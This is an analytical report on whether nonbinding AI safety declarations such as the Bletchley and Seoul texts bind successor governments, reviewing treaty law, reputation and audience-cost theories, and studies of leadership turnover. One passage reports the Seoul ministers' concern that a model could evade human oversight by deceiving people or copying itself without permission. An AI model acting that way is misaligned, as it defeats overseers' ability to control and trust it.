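# How far nonbinding international AI safety declarations constrain states after a change of leadership

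## The declarations and what it means for one to constrain a government

Since November 2023 governments have issued a series of public joint declarations on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The first came from a summit at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable AI models might cause catastrophic harm. These declarations are nonbinding, meaning that they create no obligation under international law. Several of the governments that took part have since changed hands. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who hosted the summit, lost office in July 2024, and Donald Trump's administration replaced Joe Biden's in January 2025. Whether such promises affect leaders who did not make them is an old question in climate policy, migration and arms control, where the record is much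 longer than it is for AI.

### Treaties, executive agreements and nonbinding declarations

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) explain in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* that the parties to a treaty have a duty to observe its terms, that a state that violates them bears legal responsibility, and that the injured state may seek reparations or take countermeasures. The duty falls on the state, so a new government inherits its predecessor's treaties. Withdrawing takes a formal step and often a waiting period. The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it was leaving the Paris Agreement on climate change, but it remained a party for another year.

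"Executive agreement" is a term of American domestic law. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty, and presidents have long avoided this requirement by basing binding agreements on another authority, such as a statute, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers. The distinction hardly matters to other countries because an executive agreement is a treaty under international law and carries the same duties.

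A nonbinding declaration carries none of those duties. Under US federal regulations, as published in the eCFR, the parties to an international agreement must intend it to be legally binding and "not merely of political or personal effect". Because a nonbinding declaration creates no legal obligation, a new government can drop its predecessor's without invoking a withdrawal clause, waiting out a notice period or seeking a vote in the legislature. It can announce that it no longer supports the text or simply ignore it.

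Joining is just as easy, which partly explains why governments chose this form for AI. The US executive branch maintains that it can make nonbinding agreements on almost any subject without asking Congress. Binding ones have become hard to get. Bradley and colleagues count about 23 treaties a year sent to the Senate under Bill Clinton, 12 under George W. Bush and 5 under Barack Obama. Secretary of State John Kerry told Congress that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty because "you can't pass a treaty anymore". Bradley and colleagues collected more than 3,000 American nonbinding agreements, partly through freedom-of-information requests to over twenty agencies, and through inquiries abroad they found a similar shift to such agreements in many other countries. The US government, in a submission to the International Law Commission (the UN body that drafts and clarifies rules of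 international law), praised these agreements for their flexibility and their "minimal procedural or other requirements".

Congress tightened the procedure slightly in 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) describes an amendment that requires the Secretary of State to send Congress, every month, the texts of nonbinding instruments likely to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, along with the legal authority for each. Instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies are exempt. The president does not need Congress's approval to sign a nonbinding instrument.

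Governments sometimes disagree about whether an agreement is binding. The United States regarded the Iran deal as nonbinding, while Iran insisted that it was binding. The International Law Commission is now working on this problem. Fife (2026), who chairs its Drafting Committee, presented five draft conclusions in June. The research centre ICLRC describes the aim as helping states distinguish the two kinds of agreement without turning one into the other. The AI declarations are easy to classify as nonbinding because they have no clauses on ratification, entry into force, withdrawal or disputes, and their verbs are "affirm", "recognise", "resolve", "intend" and "plan".

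A nonbinding text can still be useful. Bradley and colleagues argue that it often works much as a binding agreement does, because international law itself is weakly enforced and depends a good deal on coordination, reciprocity and reputation. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* makes the more modest point that nonbinding instruments may create moral and political incentives to comply. Legal form is also only one of the ways in which agreements differ. *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, a 2005 article by the legal scholar Kal Raustiala, treats it as separate from monitoring and from depth (how far an agreement asks states to depart from what they would do anyway). A nonbinding text can therefore ask more of states than a binding treaty does.

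### What governments promised at Bletchley and Seoul

The UK government's official text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ends with a list of "the countries represented" where a treaty would have signatures. New Zealand, which did not attend the summit, "joined the commitment" in October 2024. People usually call these countries signatories, which is fine as long as the word isn't taken to imply a legal act.

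The Bletchley Declaration remains the starkest of the founding texts on risk. Its participants saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in the most significant capabilities of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. They were concerned about both misuse by people and failures of control, where a system does not do what humans intend, and were particularly worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

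The declaration's promises are weaker than its account of the risks. The participants "resolve" to do four things: work together on AI through existing forums, intensify their cooperation on frontier risks, support an international network of safety research, and keep up a global dialogue. They also set out an agenda that included risk-based national policies, tools for safety testing and greater expertise inside government. An outsider can check parts of this, such as whether a government employs people who can test a frontier model, although the participants set no level that would count as enough. The easiest item to verify was the expectation of "meeting again in 2024", which they did in Seoul that May.

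A smaller group had already formed at Bletchley. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement issued on the summit's second day, covers ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China was not among them. Leaders of the same ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the EU issued two texts in Seoul on 21 May 2024.

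The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) refers to a "broad range of risks" but does not mention catastrophic risk, and it gives safety the same weight as innovation and inclusivity. Its most concrete sentence expresses support for "existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and research their risks. The United Kingdom already had one, so for at least one participant the sentence endorsed work in progress.

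The annex to that declaration, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), covers cooperation among those institutes. It does not mention catastrophic or severe risk either. The leaders announced a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They listed steps that "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and building evaluations together, and they said they intended to "report progress", without saying to whom or when. An outsider can check whether the network exists. The UK government used firmer language in its press release, where it said the agreement "has committed nations to work together to launch an international network". Host governments have an interest in making a summit sound productive, so the text is a safer guide to what was agreed.

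Ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued the Seoul Ministerial Statement the next day. The list in the Australian government's collection *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) omits Brazil, China and Ireland, which were on Bletchley's list, and adds Mexico and New Zealand. Ireland had some indirect representation through the EU. The ministers did not use the word "catastrophic" either, but they described danger more exactly than anyone had at Bletchley. They said a model could pose "severe risks" by giving meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

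They also made the only dated pledge in the Seoul texts, which was to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. The ministers recognised a growing role for their governments in promoting credible outside evaluations of dangerous models developed on their territory. A looser test for any of the 27 is whether such evaluations happen.

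The founding texts create no secretariat, reporting format or regular review, and no one is responsible for asking states whether they are meeting their commitments. For the leaders' session in Seoul, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) programme scheduled updates from "a limited number of participants" on how they were meeting their Bletchley commitments.

### Why it is hard to catch a government breaking one of these promises

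A government can be said to have broken a promise only if it is clear who owed what, by when, and to what standard. The threshold pledge comes closest to specifying all of this, but it still falls short. Its deadline, the French summit, is clear. Its standard is only an "ambition" to develop proposals "for consideration", which a government could satisfy with a discussion paper. The pledge was also made by "we", meaning 27 countries and the EU together, so if no proposals had appeared by the summit, nobody could have said which of the 28 was at fault.

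The sentence on institutes has a different weakness, which is that it also covers research programmes and "other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies". If a new government had closed its AI safety institute a month after Seoul, but moved a few of the staff to a regulator or funded some university research, it could plausibly argue that it was still doing what its predecessor had endorsed. Bletchley is looser still, because it uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, including in the key passage on frontier risk, where the participants undertake to "identify, understand and as appropriate act".

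Some of this vagueness comes with the legal form. The US Department of Energy's *International Commitments Primer* says a binding agreement must be specific about what the parties undertake, including criteria for enforcement and performance. The Congressional Research Service (2023) notes that State Department rules under an earlier version of the reporting law excluded arrangements lacking "precision and specificity". Negotiators who want to avoid legal obligation therefore have some reason not to use wording that would make a breach obvious. But Bradley and colleagues point out that a nonbinding agreement can have precise terms and even an enforcement mechanism. The governments at Bletchley and Seoul chose not to promise a number of staff, a date or an annual report, though they could have done so while keeping the texts nonbinding.

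If a declaration is so vague that almost any AI policy is compatible with it, a government's apparent compliance is weak evidence that the declaration had any effect.

### Constraint as a difference from what would have happened

The useful sense of "constraint" is narrower than compliance. A declaration constrains a government to the extent that the government acts differently than it would have if the declaration had never been signed. If Y₁ is what a government does after its state has signed, and Y₀ is what the same government would have done with no declaration, the constraint is Y₁ − Y₀. Only Y₁ can be observed, and most of the difficulty in this subject lies in estimating Y₀.

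For example, a new government might cut the budget of its AI testing body from $100 million to $60 million, and critics might call this a betrayal of the declaration. If the government would otherwise have shut the body down, but kept it open to avoid embarrassment with allies, the declaration preserved $60 million a year of testing, whereas if it had always planned to cut to $60 million, the declaration had no effect. A successor that raises the budget to $150 million complies fully, but it may be following its own convictions rather than being constrained by the declaration. A declaration can even leave later governments less constrained, for example if an earlier government signed it instead of passing a law that would have bound them.

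One way to estimate Y₀ is to compare signatories with states that did not sign. Screening biases this comparison, because states that already intended to act are the most likely to sign and would look better than the others even if signing had no effect. Also, hardly any important state stayed out of the AI declarations. The United States, China, the United Kingdom and France were all at Bletchley. The lists differ slightly, as with Brazil's presence at Bletchley and absence from the Ministerial Statement, but these differences offer far too few comparisons for statistics. Another approach is to compare a state's behaviour before it signed with its behaviour after its leader changed. The change of leader removes the person who chose to sign, and with that person some of the private conviction that might otherwise explain the state's behaviour. A successor who dislikes the declaration and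 acts on it anyway is much better evidence of constraint than a successor who agrees with it.

### What can happen after a leader changes

There are four outcomes to distinguish after a change of leadership. Continued action means that the new government keeps doing what the declaration describes, whether or not it mentions the text. A lapse means that it stops without announcing it. A formal exit is an announced withdrawal. Renewed endorsement means that the new government publicly reaffirms the declaration or signs a successor.

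These can overlap, because two concern what a government does and two concern what it declares. A government can endorse a declaration at a summit while the programme behind it runs out of money, or denounce a declaration while its technical agencies carry on much as before. Refusing to sign a new text is also different from leaving an earlier one. The United States and the United Kingdom did not leave the Bletchley Declaration by declining to sign the statement from the Paris summit of February 2025.

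Of the four, lapse is likely to be common and formal exit rare for texts like these. An announced exit attracts criticism from other states and from supporters of the policy at home, and the government gains no legal freedom because it was never legally bound. A government would announce one mainly to please an audience that wants a public break. The lack of announced exits is therefore weak evidence that governments still follow the declarations. Official records do not help much either. The UK government's website now labels the Seoul texts as dating from "the 2022 to 2024 Sunak Conservative government", which shows who issued them but not whether the current government stands by them.

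Five kinds of evidence can show what actually happened, and they vary a good deal in how much they can prove:

- Signatures on later declarations, together with public statements about earlier ones. These are easy to date and count. They are also cheap for a government to give, particularly when the new text asks for little.
- Budgets for testing and safety research. Money is harder to fake than support, and the figures come out every year. They also move for reasons unrelated to any declaration, such as general austerity or a boom in AI spending, so a figure needs comparing with the trend around it.
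- Institutions: whether the safety institute and the network among institutes still exist, with what mandate and how many staff. Names are a poor guide here, since several institutes have taken new ones, and what matters is whether the work changed along with the name.
- Laws that require developers to test models, report incidents or limit severe risks. A statute is the most durable of these measures because a successor usually needs a legislative majority to repeal it. It is also easy to credit to the wrong cause. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, two and a half years before Bletchley.
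- Conduct, such as testing models before release, sharing results with other governments, or contributing to the joint scientific reports that ministers welcomed in Seoul. This is nearest to what the declarations are for, and the hardest to observe, because much of the testing happens in private between companies and agencies.

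## Theories of why a new government might keep a nonbinding promise

A government that rejects the aims of a declaration its predecessor signed needs some reason to keep following it. Scholars of international law and politics have suggested several, mostly with treaties in mind. Statistical studies and experiments have since tested some of them, but the tests are easier to judge once the steps of each argument are clear.

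### The reputation of the state

The best-known argument is that a state that breaks its word will find later deals harder to make. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman's 2008 book *How International Law Works* is built around three incentives to comply, which the political scientist Thompson summarises as reciprocity (others stop cooperating in turn), retaliation (others punish) and reputation (others stop trusting the state as a partner). Reciprocity and retaliation work poorly when countries face a shared danger, so reputation is the main incentive. If one country stops testing AI models for dangerous abilities, for example, its partners gain nothing by stopping too.

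*Reputation and International Law* (Guzman, 2006) sets out how reputation might lead a state to keep a promise. Other states estimate how much a state would give up before breaking its word, and their estimate is higher for a state with a good reputation than for one with a poor reputation. If keeping a promise requires giving up less than the lower estimate, both kinds of state keep it, and if it requires giving up more than the higher estimate, both break it. Observers learn nothing in either case. Between the two estimates, a state loses reputation if it breaks a promise others expected it to keep, and gains reputation if it keeps one they expected it to break. A good reputation is worth some sacrifice because partners concede more in exchange for promises they believe, and it is worth most to states with many negotiations ahead of them.

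Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, extend Guzman's argument about legal obligations to "soft law", the legal term for nonbinding commitments between states. They think nonbinding promises work through the same mechanisms as treaties but have a smaller effect, other things being equal.

If a reputation for keeping promises belongs to the state, a new government inherits it and will damage it by dropping an old promise. The legal scholar Brewster, in *The limits of reputation on compliance* (2009), doubts that it belongs to the state. Governments decide whether to comply, and a government with two years left will weigh only the consequences of those two years, although the state will also bear the later ones. A government's concern for foreign opinion also varies. A US president, for example, may care more about it in the first year of a term than in a re-election year.

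Other governments can also see that an election has taken place. Brewster gives the example of the Bush administration's treatment of detainees at Guantanamo Bay, which many commentators thought had damaged America's reputation for obeying the Geneva Conventions. If foreigners blamed the administration, a new president could repair the damage fairly easily. If they blamed American voters, repair would take several elections. If they blamed a constitution that gives presidents wide discretion abroad, it might take a constitutional change or a long record of restraint. A reputation that belongs to the state itself barely changes with any one government's conduct, so it gives that government little reason to behave well.

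A state may have different reputations on different subjects. Guzman argues that a breach does the most damage to a state's reputation in the field where it occurs, and less in more distant fields. Brewster replies that a breach in one field can even make a state look more reliable in another. For example, a Green Party government may keep environmental treaties and break a trade agreement that gets in their way. A government that doesn't care about AI safety would lose very little by abandoning an AI declaration if it lost trust only on that subject.

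Punishing a state for breaking a promise is even harder when states need one another to take part. Guzman expected reputation to work well for such problems because many states can withdraw their trust without harming themselves. But Brewster points to the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, whose members did not want to exclude a country that missed its emissions target because exclusion would have done more harm than the breach. AI safety looks similar when a country is home to leading developers. Its partners want access to its testing and technical staff, and would probably not give that up to punish it.

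Guzman reasonably answers part of this by arguing that a state whose reputation is divided still has a reason to protect the good part, and that reputation only needs to put "a thumb on the scale" to matter. But an effect of unspecified size is consistent with any outcome. Brewster notes that one could use the theory to argue that the American steel tariffs of 2002, which violated World Trade Organization (WTO) law, did either great or trivial harm to the country's reputation.

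The main difficulty in applying Guzman's model to a hostile successor is that, in the model, a state loses no reputation by breaking a promise that everyone expects it to break. A candidate who campaigns against a declaration and wins has already told other governments what to expect. Reputation should therefore restrain a government whose intentions are unclear more than one that is openly hostile.

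### The reputation of the leader

Other governments may go further and hold grudges against individual leaders. *Punishing the Prince* (McGillivray and Smith, 2008) argues that punishing leaders, and not the nations they represent, encourages cooperation. Alastair Smith's earlier essay for the Hoover Institution, *Personalizing Crises* (1999), explains the reasoning. When a leader cheats, foreign governments withdraw their cooperation for as long as that leader holds office. Citizens suffer from the loss and can end it by replacing the leader, so leaders who foresee this are more careful about cheating. Once the offender leaves office, the new leader starts with a clean record and cooperation resumes.

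Smith's main case was the Kosovo war. Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, said publicly in July 1999 that Yugoslavia would not get the reconstruction aid it needed while Slobodan Milošević was president. Smith thought the threat was good but came too late, because NATO made it only after the bombing had ended. Such a threat can deter only if the leader and the citizens know about it in advance. Its effect also depends on domestic institutions, because citizens who cannot easily remove a leader cannot easily restore cooperation.

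The theory is harder to apply to inherited promises, because a successor who carries none of the predecessor's blame may still inherit the predecessor's promises. If other governments saw the Bletchley Declaration as Rishi Sunak's personal promise, his successor could drop it without cheating anyone. But if they saw it as Britain's promise, they would treat dropping it as cheating by the successor and hold it against him until he left office.

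Partners who expect a promise to last only as long as the leader who made it will give less in return for it from the start. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Standard models of reassurance assume that a state has a fixed "type", a set of preferences that others cannot observe directly. In reality, a state's leaders change, and its aims change with them. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. A promise that others would believe if the type were fixed may not convince them once they allow for the next election.

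The theory also works only if someone is able and willing to punish. In Smith's examples, the United States and its allies impose sanctions over war and ethnic cleansing. It's hard to imagine any government isolating another for no longer acting on an AI declaration, particularly if the government that stopped is American. Partners who expect a friendlier leader in a few years also have good reason to wait quietly, so the hostile leader has little to fear.

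### Audiences at home

A leader who breaks a public promise may lose supporters at home, either because they want the policy or because they value leaders who keep their word. Political scientists call this loss an audience cost. In this theory, the leader keeps the promise to avoid losing people who help keep them in office. Patell and Guest class this as a way of "tying hands", because the leader suffers the loss only if the commitment fails.

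Voters can hardly accuse a successor of breaking a promise that somebody else made. A successor may still face pressure from people who want the policy itself, such as researchers, campaigners, some companies and legislators, who can quote the declaration when they complain. A nonbinding text is a weaker tool for them than a binding one. Raustiala argues that domestic advocates usually demand binding agreements, partly because these are more public and give interest groups more ways into the political process. Guzman and Meyer accept some of this but doubt that groups which lobby year after year would keep preferring binding texts if nonbinding ones sometimes got them more.

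When the leader changes, the supporting coalition (the groups whose backing keeps a leader in office) often changes too. The new coalition may be indifferent to the declaration or pleased to see it go, so the audience cost of abandoning it would be zero or negative. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to foreign adversaries, especially if the breach seemed to benefit the United States. Their doubt is relevant to a declaration whose participants include China.

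Even governments hostile to international cooperation seem to dislike being accused of breaking the rules. *Strategies of Contestation*, a paper on how governments respond to international law, describes how the first Trump administration reacted when the International Criminal Court considered investigating Americans. Officials denounced the court as illegitimate and then imposed sanctions on its staff. The paper takes this as a sign that such a government can still feel compelled to answer an alleged violation. That may be right, but the administration answered by attacking the court and did not move towards what the court wanted.

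### Agencies that keep working

The theories so far depend on someone caring that a government broke its word. Another, associated with the legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter and with Raustiala, is that regulators, police forces and technical agencies deal directly with their foreign counterparts, and these transgovernmental networks can continue when leaders change. A declaration might start this process by giving ministers a reason to create an office and hire staff, who then share methods and data with similar offices abroad. Other departments and companies come to rely on the office's work. If a hostile government later closed the office, it would lose something useful, regardless of who signed the declaration.

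Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, mentions two informal arrangements. The American and Israeli intelligence services, the CIA and Mossad, made a secret agreement in 1951 and were still cooperating under informal accords four decades and many elections later. American and European competition officials gave up on a merger treaty because it was too complicated and would have needed approval from Congress and the European member states. They instead discussed regular meetings and exchanges of information about current cases.

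These agencies were useful to governments of every party, but that usefulness also weakens the argument. A hostile government controls its agencies' budgets and legal mandates. It will keep the parts it finds useful and may redirect them to its own priorities, so a body set up to study catastrophic risk could survive by doing something else. An agency's survival also doesn't prove that a declaration helped, because a government may have wanted the agency for its own reasons. Britain, for example, had its AI safety institute before leaders endorsed such institutes in Seoul.

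### Choosing a promise that is easy to drop

Governments that wanted to bind their successors could have tried to negotiate a treaty. Lipson argues that states choose informal agreements because they are ambiguous. States use treaties to make promises more credible by staking their national reputation on them. They use informal agreements to avoid a visible national pledge, escape ratification, move quickly and leave room to change or renounce the agreement later. On this view, a new government that abandons such an agreement is using a freedom that the signatories deliberately kept.

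Guzman and Meyer explain why a rational state might choose a nonbinding text even though it weakens the promises the state receives. When a company breaks a contract, the damages it pays go to the other company. When a state breaks a treaty, it loses reputation or faces retaliation, and nobody receives an equivalent gain. Making a promise binding therefore deters more breaches but makes each remaining breach more wasteful. States will prefer a nonbinding text when this extra waste outweighs the benefit of deterring more breaches.

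States may also choose a nonbinding text because they are unsure whether the rules they write today will still make sense in a few years, a reason that fits AI well. A nonbinding text lets a state abandon a bad rule with little penalty and so push the others to change it, which can be quicker than renegotiating. A powerful government that opposes a good rule can use the same method against it.

Guzman and Meyer argue that caution alone does not explain why governments choose nonbinding texts, because the flexibility that frees a state from its own promises also frees other states from theirs. They also think people exaggerate how far legislatures force governments into nonbinding deals. Most governments face no legislature that is both independent and able to block a treaty, and even a US president has other ways to make a binding agreement. Most participants at Bletchley therefore probably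 chose a nonbinding declaration freely.

Raustiala suggests that a state should be willing to promise more when it isn't legally bound, so a nonbinding agreement may change behaviour more than a binding one would have. Guzman and Meyer agree that this is often true. Governments don't seem to have made that trade at Bletchley and Seoul, where their promises were vague as well as nonbinding.

The trade-off argument explains why governments sign these texts much better than it explains what happens after they sign. It implies that leaving has few consequences, but many governments won't bother to leave.

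### The sceptics

In the 1990s many scholars found that states mostly keep their international agreements, with hardly any enforcement. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, leading members of what critics called the managerial school, blamed the remaining breaches on vague texts, weak administrative capacity and social or economic change, and recommended advice and assistance instead of punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the finding but thought it was weak evidence of whether agreements work.

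They give the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals harms school orchestras. She counts the wrong notes at concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and in a district that has not. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But orchestras with little time to rehearse choose easier music. States also choose their agreements, and they seldom spend years negotiating ones they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance may only show that the agreements are easy to keep.

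The missing variable is depth, or how far an agreement moves states from what they would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating what states would have done from the situation at the time of signing or the trend beforehand. Their model of two countries cutting tariffs shows why depth requires enforcement. Without a treaty, each country would charge a tariff of 100 percent. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so deterring cheating takes a longer punishment. In their example, two periods of punishment are enough to support a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

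Their historical cases mostly fit this argument. The first arms limitation agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels. SALT II, in 1979, allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Its limits matched what both sides already planned, so Ronald Reagan's later observance of it, after he had campaigned against it, is weak evidence that commitments bind successors. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. In trade, by contrast, governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s and at the same time gave the WTO stronger powers to authorise retaliation. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was ambitious but had little enforcement, and several signatories cheated. Japan's battleship *Yamato* weighed 95 percent more than Japan had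 announced.

The screening problem follows directly from this argument, and Guzman's theory also allows for it. He gives the example of Iceland and Lesotho promising not to invade each other, and notes that neither would improve its reputation by keeping the promise.

The awkward cases for Downs and colleagues are the treaties that removed intermediate-range missiles and cut conventional forces and strategic weapons around the end of the Cold War, which were deep but had no real enforcement. They answer that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so what it would have done without the treaties is no guide to what its successors would have done. They also concede that their argument loses its force if governments are rarely tempted to cheat.

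The depth of an agreement is how far it requires a government to depart from what it would have done anyway, so it can change whenever the leadership does. A declaration that required no change from the leader who signed it can require a large one from a successor who wants to do the opposite. Enforcement then becomes necessary for the first time, but the declaration provides none.

### A worked example

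The following numbers are invented, and are only meant to show how these arguments fit together. Suppose a successor gains B = 5 by dropping a commitment, in money saved and supporters pleased. The cost of dropping it is

s × V + D + K

where V is the cooperation that partners might withhold, s is the share of the blame that passes to the successor, D is the domestic cost and K is the cost of losing useful offices. Let V = 10, s = 0.2, D = 1 and K = 1. The total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. That is less than 5, so the successor drops the commitment. If the offices have become more useful and K = 4, the total is 2 + 1 + 4 = 7, and the successor keeps it.

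The theories differ mainly over the size of these terms. If reputation belonged wholly to the state, s would be 1 and the cost would be 12 even with K = 1. If partners blamed only the leader who signed, s would be 0 and the cost would be 2. The break-even value of s in the first case is 0.3, so a fairly small change in how foreigners assign blame would change the decision. Brewster's point about exclusion concerns V. If partners could bear to withhold cooperation worth only 2, a successor who inherited all the blame would still face a cost of 4 and drop the commitment. A supporting coalition that dislikes the declaration makes D negative.

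The example assumes that a new government must keep or drop the whole commitment. Real governments can keep only part of it, for instance by keeping a useful testing office while ignoring everything the declaration says about catastrophic risk. They then avoid losing K and give up very little else.

### Why lapse usually costs less than formal exit

Partners and domestic critics may take some time to notice that a government has let a commitment lapse, and then they have to argue about whether it has broken a vague promise. Suppose a lapse therefore attracts half the foreign and domestic blame of an announced exit. With the original numbers, the total penalty is 0.5 × (2 + 1) + 1 = 2.5 for a lapse and 4 for a formal exit, so the successor's net gain is 2.5 from a lapse and 1 from an exit. With K = 4, the penalty for even a lapse is 5.5, so the successor still keeps the commitment.

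Guzman notes that a treaty that has been dormant for so long that nobody expects anyone to follow it should have no effect on reputation. A government can reach that point by doing nothing for long enough, without an obvious breach. It can also revive the commitment later without publicly reversing its position.

In the example, a formal exit would be worth announcing only if it brought the successor more than 1.5 in extra benefit, most obviously by pleasing supporters. Guzman and Meyer's account of states that break rules to change them suggests that a successor might also announce its exit to persuade other states to abandon the declaration. It could not persuade them if they were unsure whether it had abandoned the declaration itself.

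### What each theory predicts of a hostile successor

| Theory | What the hostile successor does | What would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| State reputation | Keeps up the commitment while it needs many other deals with the same partners, and cares less as its time in office runs out | Partners treat the state no worse on any subject after it drops the commitment |
| Leader reputation | Drops a promise that partners regard as the predecessor's, and relations recover quickly when the next leader arrives | Partners still distrust the state's promises under a friendlier leader |
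| Domestic audiences | Keeps the commitment only if people in its own coalition want it, and otherwise may reject it loudly | A government whose supporters oppose the commitment keeps it without any foreign pressure |
| Agencies and networks | Drops the language and keeps the technical work it finds useful, perhaps under a new name | The government closes an office that its own departments and companies rely on |
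| Soft law as a trade-off | Lets the commitment lapse or leaves it at little cost, and partners accept this | Partners respond as severely as they would to a broken treaty |
| The sceptics | Does whatever it would have done without the declaration | The government keeps paying for something it plainly doesn't want |

The predictions about agencies and the sceptics' predictions are the hardest to tell apart, because a useful office would survive a change of leadership under both. They differ on whether the office would have existed without the declaration. If it would have, the sceptics are right and its survival is not evidence that the declaration had an effect. But if an earlier government created the office because of the declaration, the declaration still affects what the state does, even if the new leader has never read it.

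## Statistical studies of commitments after leaders change

To choose between the sceptics and their critics, researchers need an estimate of what governments would have done without their commitments, which a single case rarely provides. Political scientists have therefore collected data on many leadership changes and looked at what states did afterwards. Most of these studies measure how much a state's behaviour shifts when its leader changes. That doesn't establish whether a commitment constrained the new leader, because behaviour can shift a lot even when the commitment prevented a larger shift.

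An agreement's effect can grow even as compliance falls after a change of leaders. Suppose that 100 states sign an agreement, 90 comply, and 80 would have complied without it. The agreement's effect is 10 percentage points. Then all 100 states get new leaders who like the agreement less. Now 55 comply, and 40 would have done so without it. Compliance has dropped by 35 points, but the effect has grown to 15. If the new leaders were instead keener than the old ones, compliance could stay at 90 while the effect fell to zero, because all 90 would have complied anyway. Researchers can observe how many states comply, but they have to estimate how many would have complied without the agreement, and studies of turnover usually don't include that estimate.

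### How researchers identify a new supporting coalition

Much of this work uses CHISOLS, a dataset that Michaela Mattes, Brett Ashley Leeds and Naoko Matsumura published in 2016. It records every change of leader and marks those in which the supporting coalition changed too. The coalition changes in a democracy when the successor comes from a different political party, and in an autocracy when power passes to a different ruling clique or regime, so a succession within a royal family or a military junta doesn't count. According to *Arming the new Sheriff in Town* (Mehrl, 2025), about half of all leadership changes are also changes of coalition. Britain's change of government in 2024 and America's in 2025 would both qualify.

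Party is only a rough measure of which groups support a leader. In an interview about this research, *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, Mattes (2023) gave the example of Olaf Scholz, who succeeded Angela Merkel as German chancellor in 2021. Scholz's Social Democrats had governed in coalition with Merkel's Christian Democrats, so Mattes expected little change in foreign policy. She also attributed Joe Biden's continuation of much of Donald Trump's trade policy partly to their competition for blue-collar workers. A rule based on party would treat both successions as complete changes in the leader's supporters. Such errors make the effect of a real change in supporters look smaller than it is.

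### Alliances, UN votes and trade

The strongest evidence that commitments survive a change of leader comes from military alliances. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) studied which bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001 were ended early by a partner. Nondemocratic states were more likely to end an alliance early after a change in the coalition supporting their leader. In democracies, such a change had no effect on the probability. The measure doesn't count governments that let an inherited alliance they disliked expire, so it probably overstates how willing new leaders are to maintain alliances.

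Mattes, Leeds and Royce Carroll applied the same approach to votes in the UN General Assembly in *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change* (2015). They found that a state's voting shifts when a leader with a different coalition takes over, and that the shift is weaker in democracies. Smith (2016) measured how closely states vote with the United States and also found more realignment after a change of leader, especially where the leader depends on a small group. These states tended to drift towards a neutral position, so friends of the United States could become cooler and enemies less hostile.

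As with AI declarations, the executive usually decides UN votes alone, and the votes create no legal obligation. But a government that votes for a resolution one year hasn't promised to vote the same way the next, so these studies measure how consistent a state's positions are and don't directly measure whether it keeps its promises.

Studies of how leadership changes affect trade have produced conflicting results. McGillivray and Smith (2004), in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States*, found that trade falls after a change of leader in states whose leaders rely on small coalitions but stays fairly constant in democracies. Similarly, trade disputes at the World Trade Organization increase under new leaders, and the increase is larger in autocracies. But Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, found that trade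 also shifts in democracies when a leader with a different coalition takes office.

The studies may disagree partly because they count leadership changes differently. McGillivray and Smith look at whether the leader changed, while Leeds and Mattes look at whether the leader's supporting coalition changed. If trade changed by 6 percent under a new coalition and not at all under a new leader with the same coalition, a study with equal numbers of both cases would find an average change of 3 percent, which is much harder to detect.

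### Why democracies often look steadier

Leeds and Mattes studied alliances, UN votes, sanctions and trade in countries with more than 500,000 people between 1919 and 2018. New coalitions were associated with policy change in all four areas, though for sanctions this held only when they excluded the United States, which rarely drops its sanctions. Democracies were at least as steady as other states, and often steadier, except on trade.

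One of the two reasons Mattes gives is that democratic leaders need many supporters, so successive leaders are likely to share some of them. If leaders drew their supporters at random, one who needed half the population would share half of those supporters with the previous leader, while one who needed 5 percent would share only 5 percent of them. Support isn't random, though, and in a country split into two hostile camps the overlap could be close to zero. Mattes worries about this, and about politics in which undoing the other side's work becomes a goal in itself.

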